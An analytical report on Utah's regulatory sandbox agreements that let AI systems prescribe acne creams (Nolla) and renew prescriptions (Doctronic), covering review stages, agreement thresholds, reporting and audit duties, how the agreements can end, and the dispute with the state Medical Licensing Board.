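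The list doesn't include a fall in the agreement rate. If the rate dropped from 96% in Stage 1 to 90% in Stage 2, Nolla would fail the gate to Stage 3, but none of the three triggers would return it to Stage 1. The list also seems to omit a missed hard stop that caused no harm. If a 17-year-old got past the identity check and used azelaic acid without trouble, there would be no severe adverse event, so the parties would have to decide whether the mistake counted as a critical system failure. Nolla's safety protocol in Schedule B may cover these situations, since applicants have to explain how they would return to an earlier phase.

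In Stage 3, the Office also requires "immediate 100% review of any reported adverse event or clinical disagreement". This probably means that a physician must review each such case, since a single disagreement would otherwise return the whole service to full review. If a physician finds in the monthly sample that the AI overlooked a patient's allergy, it would be sensible to search the unreviewed prescriptions for the same error, but the published rule doesn't require this.

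The Office doesn't explain how a pilot that has been returned to full review can leave it again. Nolla might have to pass the Stage 1 gate from the beginning, or it might only have to fix the problem and get the Office's approval. The FAQ also doesn't say whether the renewed review would need one physician or two.

Full review would be difficult to restore at short notice. If a review takes five minutes, two physicians who each check 1,000 prescriptions a month need about 167 hours in total, while one physician checking 150 cases in Stage 3 needs about 12.5. Nolla would have to find more than ten times as much physician time or make patients wait. The difference also gives the company a strong financial reason to reach Stage 3 and stay there.

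### Doctronic's phases and its revised gate

Doctronic's refill pilot also moves from review before a prescription goes out to review afterward and then to sampling. So does Legion Health's, which the Utah Department of Commerce describes as using phased human review to measure the AI against licensed clinicians. Doctronic's terms differ from Nolla's in several ways:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
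| Review before a prescription goes out | Originally the first 250 patients | The first 100 patients |
| Physicians reviewing each case at this point | One | Two |
| Review of every case afterward | The next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Later sampling | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |
| Required agreement rate | No number in the signed agreement | 95% |

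Nolla has the stricter standard in Stage 1, but Doctronic planned to have physicians review about twice as many patients before sampling began (1,250, against at most 600 for Nolla). This is surprising because Nolla's AI has more to decide, though the lower risk of acne creams partly justifies the smaller number.

The absence of a number in Doctronic's agreement is harder to justify. The contract lists benchmarks for each phase but doesn't say what score Doctronic must reach on any of them. The first-phase benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, its agreement with physicians, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. The Office now tells the public that a tool ordinarily has to meet "a numeric agreement rate" before review becomes lighter, so either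 the parties set one for Doctronic later or the pilot is an exception.

In Doctronic's pilot, when the AI and a physician disagree, the company analyzes the case and rates its medical risk on a previously published scale. About three months after the launch, the Utah Department of Commerce reported that all the disagreements so far fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The published accounts of Nolla's pilot don't mention such ratings. They would make Nolla's 95% more informative, because 5 disagreements over the strength of a cream are much less worrying than 5 missed cases of skin cancer.

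The state has since changed the condition for leaving Doctronic's first phase. According to the Office's FAQ, the pilot previously advanced after 250 prescriptions in total (the signed agreement counts 250 patients). Now each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, still subject to the Office's approval. Dinsmore also describes the threshold as 250 renewals per drug class, but its summary omits the phase before 10% sampling, in which physicians review every case after the fact.

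The revision fixes a serious weakness. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients might mostly have renewed common drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol. If only 5 had renewed a blood thinner, the AI could still have started renewing blood thinners by itself. Even with no errors in those 5 cases, the true error rate could have been as high as 45%. With 250 error-free cases in the group, that upper limit falls to about 1.2%.

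Requiring 250 reviews for each drug group makes the first phase much longer. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular drugs, eye drugs and drugs for mental health. If the Office uses these classes as its groups, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI could renew drugs from all of them on its own. Commonly prescribed groups would advance first, and rarely prescribed ones might never reach 250 reviews during the pilot.

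Nolla's published condition is a single agreement rate for all patients, a weakness that the state removed from Doctronic's condition. Suppose the AI prescribes azelaic acid to 10 of the first 100 patients, and physicians disagree with 5 of those prescriptions and no others. Nolla would reach 95% agreement even though physicians disagreed with half of the azelaic acid prescriptions. The AI could also do badly for patients with dark skin and still pass, because the first 100 patients in Utah may include only a few of them. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, and image software trained mainly on light skin often performs worse on it.

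## Reporting duties, audits and how the agreement can end

Once Nolla's AI prescribes without a physician's prior approval, the state learns how well the AI performs mainly from the company's own reports. Section 6(E) of Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refers to "mandatory reporting, statistical validation, and evaluation requirements". The Office's FAQ summarizes these duties for care pathway pilots. The Office's general guidance for health care companies is more demanding than the FAQ, but it binds Nolla only as far as the contract repeats it.

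| Deadline | Content | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | Notice of a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event | State regulators | FAQ |
| Monthly | Safety summary | The Office | FAQ |
| Quarterly | Operational report on concordance (agreement between the AI and physicians), hard stops, escalations and complaints | The Office | FAQ |
| Monthly | Data on performance, safety and adverse events, followed by a meeting | The Office | General guidance |
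| Quarterly | Public report or announcement | The public | General guidance |
| By the end of month 11 | Annual report on safety, benefits and lessons learned | The Office | General guidance |

The 24-hour notice is the most urgent duty because it also returns the service to full physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't say whether the 24 hours run from the event or from when Nolla learns of it. Only the second reading is workable for side effects, because a patient whose face is burned by a cream on Tuesday might not mention it until her weekly check-in on Sunday, too late for Nolla to report it by Wednesday. The main body of Doctronic's contract requires the company to report any adverse health outcome it becomes aware of but sets no deadline, so Nolla's rule is a clear improvement.

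The quarterly schedule is slow compared with the pilot's stages. Counting from October 5, 2026, the first quarter ends in early January 2027. By then the AI could have entered Stage 2 (on November 2) and Stage 3 (on December 28). The Office would have seen the agreement rates earlier, since Nolla must show them in order to advance. But if Nolla published its results only once a quarter, the public might not see them until physicians had stopped reviewing most cases.

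Escalations, the cases that the AI hands to a human, may be the most useful item in the quarterly report. Nolla seems to gain something by escalating less, even though the Office says it writes its agreements so that "a company gains nothing by escalating less". Each escalation takes up a clinician's time, and the patient pays the same $4.99 a month either way. A falling escalation rate could mean that the software has improved or that the company has made it less cautious. To tell which, the Office would need to compare the rate with the number of faulty prescriptions that physicians find.

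### What the guidance adds

The Utah Office of AI Policy expects a company's public quarterly report to give at least:

- the pilot's current phase;
- the date of each change of phase and the results that justified it;
- how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagreed with each other; and
- a general description of the cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the AI.

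The other figures are much easier to interpret when compared with how often physicians disagree with each other. For example, if physicians disagree with the AI about 6% of patients and with each other equally often, the AI is about as predictable as a colleague. The same 6% would indicate a problem with the AI if physicians disagreed with each other about only 1% of patients.

Nolla's two Stage 1 reviewers should provide a rough estimate of this baseline. If they disagree on 6 of the first 100 patients, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%. Stage 2 probably wouldn't make the estimate more precise unless Nolla had a second physician review some of the cases.

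The month-11 report is broader, and it is the only one on the list that directly covers whether the pilot did any good. It describes measured benefits to public health, such as better access for underserved patients, and who benefited most. The company can also use it to ask for an extension or a change in the law.

### What patients learn and where they can complain

The act requires every agreement to specify what the company must disclose to consumers. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is one example. Before the AI discusses a renewal, Doctronic must give the patient its name and contact details, say that the patient is dealing with generative AI, and explain exactly how it will use and share the patient's data. It must also explain how to complain to the Office and give a phone number or web address for complaints. The patient must acknowledge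 all this before using the service.

These disclosures don't include the AI's error rate or the pilot's current phase. The phase would matter to a patient because in Stage 1 two physicians see her case before she gets a drug, and in Stage 3 probably none will. A patient who joined in Stage 1 and returned for a different cream in Stage 3 might reasonably assume that doctors were still checking her case.

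Where a patient should complain depends on the problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy takes general concerns about a pilot and says that first-hand accounts inform its audits. The Division handles complaints about a licensed practitioner's conduct, and the state's Division of Consumer Protection handles deceptive business practices. If the AI ignored a patient's allergy, she should write to the Office, because the AI has no license for the Division to discipline, but if a reviewing physician overlooked it, she should write to the Division. Few patients will know who made the mistake, so the agencies will have to forward some complaints to each other.

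Nolla counts the complaints it receives and reports the total to the state. If someone who complains to Nolla also complains directly to the Office, auditors can check whether the complaint appears in the company's log.

### Who checks Nolla's figures

The Utah Code requires the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to "perform regular audits" of a company's use of AI while an agreement is in effect, but doesn't specify how often or how thorough the audits must be. The Office says it verifies the key figures in companies' reports, starting with safety. It also relies on outside auditing firms and academic health organizations, which examine decision logs stripped of identifying details and try to make the guardrails fail.

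The October 5 launch included outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). KPCW reported that the Office had signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organizations "to test tools and report back". University of Utah Health would fit the description of an academic health organization. But KPCW's phrase could also describe hospitals trying out AI tools in their own clinics, so it is unclear whether either will audit Nolla.

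If they do, they won't be complete outsiders. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck that the Office prepared for the Medical Board, lists two University of Utah professors and an Intermountain researcher as members of the Office's health care advisory group. That group reviews proposals before the state approves them, so an evaluator might be checking a pilot that a colleague had helped to vet. The conflict is mild and hard to avoid in a small state, but publishing the evaluators' findings in full would help.

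If a decision log records each patient's answers and the AI's decision, an evaluator can pull every case in which a patient reported a pregnancy and confirm that the AI stopped. The evaluator can also recalculate the agreement rate from the physicians' verdicts. Neither check would reveal that a patient had answered wrongly or, without usable photographs, that a severity grade was wrong. Who picks the cases also matters. Doctronic's contract requires monthly excerpts from a random sample, but the company draws the sample itself. An evaluator with access to the whole log could draw a separate one.

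The Office needs this outside help. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article from July, reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the Doctronic pilot. The slide deck includes a request for the Medical Board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. Even if most never become pilots, reading them will take time from auditing the pilots already running.

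### What the public can see

The Utah Office of AI Policy's website lists each pilot's signing date, term and relief, and links to the agreement, including Schedule B without its confidential parts. A company that wants to keep material out of the published agreement submits a written claim of business confidentiality with a short statement of its reasons. The office may then classify the material as "protected" under Utah's public records law, the Government Records Access and Management Act.

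Nolla has a fair claim to keep some things private, such as how its image model works, but not its safety results. A rival couldn't copy the software by knowing its agreement rate, for example, and a patient might well want to know that rate. The Office seems to accept this, since it asks companies in its guidance for public reports to disclose the results behind each change of phase.

The reports that companies send to the Office are not automatically public, though the Office has posted summaries for Doctronic. Anyone can file a records request for the rest, but the Office can withhold the protected parts. A request takes some effort and requires knowing what to ask for, so most people will see only what the Office or the company chooses to publish.

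### What Doctronic reported

Doctronic's pilot is the best available test of how these duties work in practice. Its contract requires a monthly report on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report must also describe complaints, trends the company's physicians have noticed, and the sample of cases.

About three months after the launch, the Office had received two monthly reports, which the Utah Department of Commerce called "in substantial compliance" with the contract. The Office and the company had agreed to limit the data at first to the main safety measures. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside red-teaming report found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system, but the Office judged that the guardrails made harm to typical users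 unlikely.

In May 2026 the Office published figures for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the rest were overly cautious.

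Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

The same data can therefore produce several agreement rates:

| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First physician, on recommended renewals | 91% |
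| Either physician, on recommended renewals | 97% |
| First physician, on escalations | 69% |
| First physician, on all cases (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%) | about 85% |

Nolla needs 95% to advance, and Doctronic's AI would reach that threshold on only one of these measures. The 97% is also the most favorable figure because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had doubted, so the second review could only raise the AI's score. Had the second physician also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, they might have disagreed with the AI on some of them.

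The 85% agreement rate is also too harsh because it combines two kinds of disagreement. In about 9 of every 100 cases, the physician thought the AI had escalated unnecessarily, which takes extra time but is fairly safe. In another 6 or 7, the AI recommended renewing a drug when the physician wasn't ready to. Those cases matter most for safety, and Nolla's reports would be clearer if they counted them separately.

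The Office wrote in its slide deck that clinicians agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". The May figures can't establish this because they don't show how often two physicians would disagree on ordinary cases. They show that the second physician usually overruled the first on doubtful ones. The Office may have had other data at the time.

The figures also come from a small sample, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The Office had begun an independent review by the time it published the figures, so it evidently didn't consider them sufficient.

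The figures also come from a version of the software that may change. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more drugs after seeing which escalations were overly cautious. The Office wrote that less caution could improve access in the long run, but that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". If Doctronic does tune the system, the 91% will be a poor guide to the new version, because the added approvals will come from cases the AI used to escalate. Nolla's reports would have the same problem unless they recorded when the software changed.

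### What the Office deferred

In January, state officials said they would track whether patients got refills on time and took their drugs, along with access, satisfaction, safety, workflow and cost, according to Medical Economics (2026). The May figures that TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare reported cover only the AI's decisions and the physicians' reactions. The Office said in its earlier update that it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, once it knew more about safety. Until then it had only anecdotes, such as praise for the service's multilingual support and 24-hour availability.

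Putting safety first is sensible, but a slow pilot can end before it reaches the deferred questions. In July, with less than four months left on Doctronic's contract, physicians were still reviewing every renewal. If Nolla's pilot moved that slowly, the state would have to decide on an extension without knowing whether patients' skin had improved.

The Office tightened Doctronic's pilot while it was running, which shows that the state can make a pilot stricter without ending it. The slide deck lists outside validation of reported data, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, clearer terms on liability, and the removal of a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, discusses whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing electronic health record before renewing a drug. The monthly reports may have had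 little to do with these changes, since the Medical Board had called for the pilot's suspension that spring.

### The annual report to the Legislature

The Office must submit a public report to the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before November 30 each year, covering the program's findings, its agreements and any legislation the Office recommends. The 2026 deadline fell eight weeks after Nolla's launch, so that year's report could include at most the first month or two of the acne pilot, when physicians were approving all or most prescriptions in advance. The 2027 report will be the first that can cover Nolla's full twelve months. It is due almost two months after the initial term ends, so the Office will have to decide on an extension before it reports to lawmakers.

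### Expiry and extension

If nobody ends Nolla's agreement early, it should expire around October 5, 2027. The company can ask for another 12 months, but the Utah Code requires it to do so at least 30 days before the agreement expires, or by September 5. The guidance's month-11 report is due around the same day. If the AI reached Stage 3 as early as possible, the Office would have about eight months of data from that stage to consider.

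The Office must grant or deny an extension request before the agreement expires, and it may grant two extensions, so the pilot could last until October 2029. The statute doesn't list grounds for an extension but tells the Office to set criteria by rule. The head of the Division, which enforces the licensing laws, had to sign before the pilot could start, but the statute lets the Office extend it without the Division's agreement. The two bodies belong to the same department and would presumably consult each other.

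The last party signed Doctronic's contract on October 24, 2025, so its twelve months ran out around October 24, 2026. In its FAQ that day, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still described any continuation as a decision it "has to make" and didn't say whether Doctronic had asked for an extension. Without an extension, the Division's promise not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice has lapsed, and physicians would have to authorize the renewals themselves. Doctronic would also have owed the Office a final report within 30 days, covering any harm to users, lawsuits and complaints.

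### Ending the agreement early

The Office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic's contract lets the company do the same, and the company's relief stops as soon as it receives notice, which can be an email. The state could therefore withdraw the AI's permission within minutes if the software were harming people. The contract doesn't give the Division the power to end the agreement, so it would have to persuade the Office to act.

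If a company breaches its agreement, the act allows immediate removal and any penalties that apply. Doctronic's contract also lets the Office first ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the company can't produce an adequate plan, the agreement "shall be nullified", after which the Division may use its normal remedies. It is unclear whether those remedies would cover only later renewals or also ones the AI had already made. A company that feared remedies for past renewals would have a strong reason to cooperate, but also a reason not to report a breach that nobody had noticed.

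### What would happen to Nolla's patients

If the agreement ended, the AI would immediately lose its permission to diagnose patients and issue prescriptions on its own; the Office says "the relief simply stops". A patient halfway through the questionnaire would need a clinician to finish the assessment. Patients who already had a cream could keep using it, and any remaining refills would probably still be valid, because the AI had permission when it issued the prescription under a physician's name. A cautious pharmacist might still call Nolla to check.

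The easiest way to keep treating these patients would be to put a clinician back in charge of each decision, as in Nolla's older American service. That needs no relief from the state, but it would take many more hours of physicians' time than Stage 3 does. Nolla might not be able to provide those hours for $4.99 a month, so patients could face a higher price or a wait.

If Nolla left Utah altogether, its patients would have to find another clinician and explain what they had already tried. Having their records would make this easier, but Doctronic's AI is exempt from the duty to give patients their records, and Nolla's may be too. Neither the act nor the main body of Doctronic's contract requires a company to warn patients that a pilot is ending or to help them find care elsewhere.

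The interruption would be less serious for Nolla's patients than for Doctronic's. If a patient stops using tretinoin, acne may return over several weeks, which is unpleasant but rarely dangerous. Someone who depends on Doctronic for a blood pressure drug may have only a 30-day supply, and stopping suddenly can be harmful.

Some harm might become known only after the pilot ends, such as a melanoma that the AI treated as acne. The Office's duty to audit applies only while the agreement is in effect. If Nolla's final report is due within 30 days, as Doctronic's is, it would probably not include a cancer that a doctor found six months later. The state would then learn of the case only if the patient complained or sued, or if Nolla chose to report it.

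## The dispute over using agreements in place of licensing

The argument over whether Utah should permit clinical AI by contract began with Doctronic's refill pilot, which the state announced in January 2026, about nine months before Nolla's. In April, most members of the Medical Board objected that the state had let software do a physician's work without asking them first. Their objections apply more strongly to Nolla, whose AI diagnoses the patient and chooses the drug.

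### The Medical Board's letter and the state's refusal

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, "pending further discussion". Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) called the signers doctors, but their letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) lists eight physicians and three physician assistants. One physician and the board's two public members did not sign.

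The signers' clinical objection was that a refill, though it looks like paperwork, requires a clinician to consider each time whether the dose is still right, whether the patient has side effects or takes a new drug that interacts with the old one, and whether the treatment still works. Without this reassessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years".

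They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The letter dates the agreement to January 6, 2026, but the last party had signed it on October 24, 2025, so the state had more than ten weeks to tell the board. The letter's signers added that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the need for medical professionals to review such a program.

Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the Division's director, refused the next day. In their reply, which the Utah Department of Commerce published, they wrote that a physician was still reviewing every refill, so the pilot was already operating safely "at the standard of care". They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome. In a footnote, they objected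 that under Utah's open-meetings law, letters of this kind may come only out of public meetings.

The board had a stronger case for blocking the later phases of the pilot than for stopping the first. The reply explains why patients were in little immediate danger, but it does much less to show that the AI could later renew drugs safely by itself, because the safety it describes comes from the physicians. It also doesn't dispute that the board heard about the pilot late. Still, suspending the pilot in April would have removed little risk, since physicians were approving every refill, and it would have stopped the collection of data on how well the AI performed.

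The board could not block either agreement. As the reply pointed out, it serves "in an advisory capacity", and the head of the Division has the power to sign or refuse an agreement. The 2024 act required the Office to work with the relevant agency, which here is the Division, not the board. The state may therefore have followed the law while leaving out the people who knew most about prescribing.

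Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said the company was taking part in the process as designed (Cabrera, 2026, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) sided with the board in May, arguing that the Office has expertise in technology but "is not a medical licensing authority" and should defer to the board on patient safety. In a July 30 letter that Public Citizen (2026) posted, 11 organizations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association, to push its members to oppose AI renewal systems.

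The later phases that worried the board have been slow to start. On November 4, Tanner (2026) wrote in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that the Doctronic pilot was still in its initial phase, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request.

### How the board got a working group

The board soon dealt with the objection about open meetings. On May 21, with Boyd and Steinagel present, it voted unanimously to ratify the letter and enter it in the record, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The two public members explained why they hadn't signed, but the minutes don't include their reasons. The board also voted to meet with the Office about how to regulate the pilots safely.

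Participants at that meeting, held on June 18, disagreed widely, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Mark Staz of the Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician and doesn't cover autonomous use. Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association, which represents the state's physicians, said AI should not replace care. Mark Sendak, a physician who runs a health AI company, said the sandbox model helps balance regulation. The State of Utah's slides for the board list him as an adviser to the Office. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, said the effort had started from "how do we do this" and not "should we do this".

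The members then discussed setting up a working group, and the board formed one that year. According to the State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, an undated set of slides, the group reviews what a proposed AI would do and the evidence on its competence, oversight and monitoring. It gives its recommendations to the Medical Board, which can pass them on to the Division as advice. This lets the board see proposals earlier, but it cannot veto them.

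Nolla's pilot was among the first to launch under this arrangement. Boyd says board members were included in developing it, so the complaint about consultation is weaker for Nolla than it was for Doctronic. But Nolla launched less than four months after the June meeting, which left the group little time to examine the program's first AI that starts treatment. Boyd's statement also doesn't show that the members supported the final terms.

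### What clinicians have said about Nolla

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, has made the clearest objection to Nolla from organized medicine. He argues that AI tools like Nolla's shouldn't practice medicine autonomously, according to a Ground News summary reposted by Responsibility2nd, which gives none of his reasoning. Taken as a general principle, his objection would rule out Stages 2 and 3 even if the AI did as well as a dermatologist.

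Most of the clinical argument in Nolla's favor comes from Fadul, the company's medical adviser, who told KSL that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live" after thorough testing. Neither KSL nor ABC News quoted an outside dermatologist or pharmacist. A dermatologist could say how often what looks like acne in a photograph is something else, which matters more to this pilot than general opinions about AI.

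Pharmacists have a more practical stake because they must decide whether to fill the prescriptions. According to Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello, associations of physicians and pharmacists responded to the Doctronic pilot by saying that AI "should NOT be making care decisions". The law firm Quarles asked how a pharmacist's own responsibility for a prescription applies when an AI has decided to renew it, and whether pharmacies will be able to tell that an AI was involved. Both questions also apply to Nolla. A pharmacist who sees only a physician's name on a tretinoin prescription has no reason to ask whether that physician has seen the patient's answers.

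### The case for agreements

Boyd's first argument for agreements is that regulation is slow. He told Managed Healthcare Executive that the state wanted innovators to be able to proceed without "waiting years and years for the government to figure itself out" (*Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation*, 2026). One of his examples is Dentacor, a Utah company that provides dental care to poor patients. Its licensed hygienists make certain diagnoses with an AI that reads X-rays, and they involve a dentist only if they and the AI disagree. The ordinary rule allows only dentists to make those diagnoses, but the AI may have made that restriction unnecessary.

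The argument is weaker for Nolla. States ban unlicensed practice to keep people of unproven skill from diagnosing and treating patients. Whether Nolla's software has that skill is an open question, so the ban is serving its original purpose. Utah needs a new procedure because licensing exams can't test software, but slow regulation alone is not enough reason to make that procedure a contract with one company.

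The Office also says it needs pilots to gather evidence on whether to change a rule. Test cases can't fully replace patients, who forget their allergies, misread questions and photograph themselves in bad light. Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician, gives the main objection in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), writing that the risks "must be measured before deployment, not discovered after harm occurs".

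But Bressman also argues that passing a board-style exam no longer means much, because an AI can do well on one and still behave unpredictably in practice. If so, someone has to watch the software handle real patients before trusting it. Nolla's Stage 1 does this at little risk, since two physicians approve each prescription first. His objection is more persuasive against the later stages, where patients receive the drug before anyone checks the AI's decision.

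The pilot is also likely to produce weaker evidence than it could. Published descriptions of its design mention no comparison group, such as similar patients receiving usual care from dermatologists. If 70% of Nolla's patients improved, the state wouldn't know whether 60% or 80% would have improved with dermatologists. A randomized trial could provide that comparison, and the Office has listed a "clinical trial framework" among the models it might adopt in the long run.

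Supporters reply that a small trial the state can stop at any time won't do much harm even if the AI performs poorly. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites Utah as an example of how to get useful tools to patients "while minimizing clinical risk" (Omaar 2026, *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*). Nolla's pilot fits that description well because it is limited to one company, one skin condition and a few creams.

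Public Citizen responds that small pilots don't stay small. It warns that temporary oversight can quickly give way to autonomous decisions, and that AI doing core medical work could become normal before there is good evidence for it. Less than a year after Doctronic's launch, the state had gone from allowing AI refills to allowing first prescriptions, and the Office had asked the board for help with about 40 more proposals. But the number of pilots has grown faster than the AI's freedom within each one, and the restrictions on Doctronic's own pilot hardly loosened in that time.

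The power to stop a pilot also helps only when someone notices the harm, and a missed skin cancer may not lead to a complaint the way a burned face probably would.

The last argument for agreements is that they could improve access to care, and even cautious observers agree that poor access is a real problem. Mello points to shortages of rural clinicians, cuts to public insurance and the unpaid work that renewals create for doctors. She concludes that the refill pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, wants to make skin care more affordable. A year of the app costs about $60 at the introductory price, while a typical visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300, according to the Ground News summary.

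Some of Mello's reasoning doesn't apply to acne. She notes that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time, so renewing them is fairly routine, but a first prescription has no such history. Patients can also already get acne drugs online from companies such as Nurx, so an expensive office visit isn't the only alternative to Nolla. If 400 of the pilot's first 500 patients would otherwise have used another telehealth service, the pilot would have expanded access for the other 100 and perhaps saved the 400 some money. The state could estimate the gain in access by asking patients at enrollment what they would have done without the app.

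### The case for licensing first

The best argument for licensing is that it tests competence before anyone treats the public. Bressman compares Utah's approach to American medicine in the nineteenth century, when poorly trained practitioners sold dubious remedies in a chaotic market. Licensing emerged in response. In 1910 the Flexner Report, a survey of North American medical schools, exposed how uneven their teaching was and led to common standards. Bressman wants a similar system for AI, with an assessment before it enters practice and continued checks afterward.

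Licensing would have a clear advantage over separate contracts because every company would face the same test. Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, while Doctronic's signed contract gave no figure. A patient can't easily tell whether that difference reflects the risks of the two products or how the negotiations went.

But nobody has written the test. Bressman says that a central authority would have to oversee the process and that it isn't clear the FDA intends to take that role. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene in Utah. Someone would also have to choose a passing score. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.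 "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said, according to Tanner.

Bressman's argument is also mainly about generative AI, in which one model can interpret lab results, set doses and advise patients. He thinks such a system resembles a human practitioner more than a medical device, so it should be tested the way practitioners are. Nolla's software chooses from a short list of approved treatments for one condition. It does a doctor's job within that task, but a broad license to practice would suit it badly. A narrow certificate for treating acne might suit it better, and would be fairly similar to its current agreement.

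The Office has also considered licensing AI. Its slides for the Medical Board describe a model in which the FDA evaluates an AI's training, the state monitors the AI through a "digital residency" and the Division then enforces the rules. Stage 1 of Nolla's pilot somewhat resembles a residency, since experienced physicians approve everything the AI does. Agreements and licensing are therefore less opposed than the dispute makes them seem. The pilots could supply the evidence for a common standard if the companies measure their results the same way.

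#### Who writes the protocol

Bressman objects that under Utah's approach, companies "define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators of their adequacy", and deploy their products before studying how well they perform. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies don't set their own benchmarks, since the Office and the Division must approve them. Both are partly right, because the company writes the first draft and the state can demand changes before it signs.

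Drug companies also design their own trials, and the FDA decides whether the results are good enough. But the FDA has decades of experience with acne drugs and publishes guidance on what their trials should measure. Utah's reviewers have no such guidance for an acne AI, so they depend more on what the company includes. A company has little reason to volunteer a benchmark it might fail, which may be one reason none of Nolla's published conditions for lighter review depends on patients' skin improving.

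#### Whether one office can promote and police

The Office's stated objectives are "Observe and Learn, Protect the Public, and Foster Innovation", and the last two can conflict. If Nolla's AI reached 94% agreement after a widely publicized launch, the Office would have to choose between holding back a pilot it had promoted and finding a reason to let it proceed.

Boyd and Steinagel answered the board's charge about money by saying that the state has no interest in any company's finances. That is a good answer, but an agency can want its program to succeed without earning anything from it. Requiring the Division's signature helps guard against this, though the Division belongs to the same department. The Office's actions are better evidence of its independence. It removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and made the test for leaving the first phase much stricter, neither of which helped the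 company.

Physicians also have a financial interest, since an AI that treats acne for $4.99 a month could take paying patients away from them. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group, includes a finding that states must not use regulation to protect the economic interests of human practitioners. The signers' concern about refills seems sincere, and the clinical reasons they gave don't depend on their motives. Still, a licensing system would have its own conflict of interest if doctors alone decided whether AI may compete with them.

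#### Who bears the risk of the trial

The company and the state both learn from the pilot, but the patient bears the consequences if the AI is wrong. Nolla's patients give informed consent and can ask for a physician at any time, and the drugs carry fairly little risk. They also pay to take part, whereas volunteers in a drug trial usually get the experimental drug free. How much the consent means depends on what patients learn from it. They would learn less from "An AI will review your photographs" than from "no doctor is likely to check this prescription", which would be the accurate description in Stage 3.

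Even physician review may protect patients less than it appears to. Public Citizen warns that professionals who check a machine's recommendations often feel pressure to approve them quickly, until the review becomes a formality. It asks medical boards to require records of when clinicians override the AI. Alan Smith, who chairs the Medical Board, said at the May meeting that an AI is only as good as the information it receives, and that patients may leave out part of their history, intentionally or not.

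Public Citizen adds that patients may struggle to find out who is responsible if something goes wrong. A physician is normally responsible for the prescriptions she signs, but it is unclear whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The first badly injured patient might therefore have to pay for the lawsuit that settles the question.

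### What other states are considering

Licensing doesn't have to mean stricter rules. The Cicero Institute's model bill would license clinical AI by its role, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the seriousness of the condition. The institute wants licensing to give any company that qualifies a lawful route to market, which is nearly the opposite of Bressman's reason. A bill before the Iowa Legislature refers to a "board of autonomous medical practice", which would put AI under a board of its own.

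Washington State's medical commission, by contrast, is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a license, according to BOC's conference presentation *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). The presentation also reports that a national coalition is preparing 2027 bills to create regulatory sandboxes like Utah's in other states.

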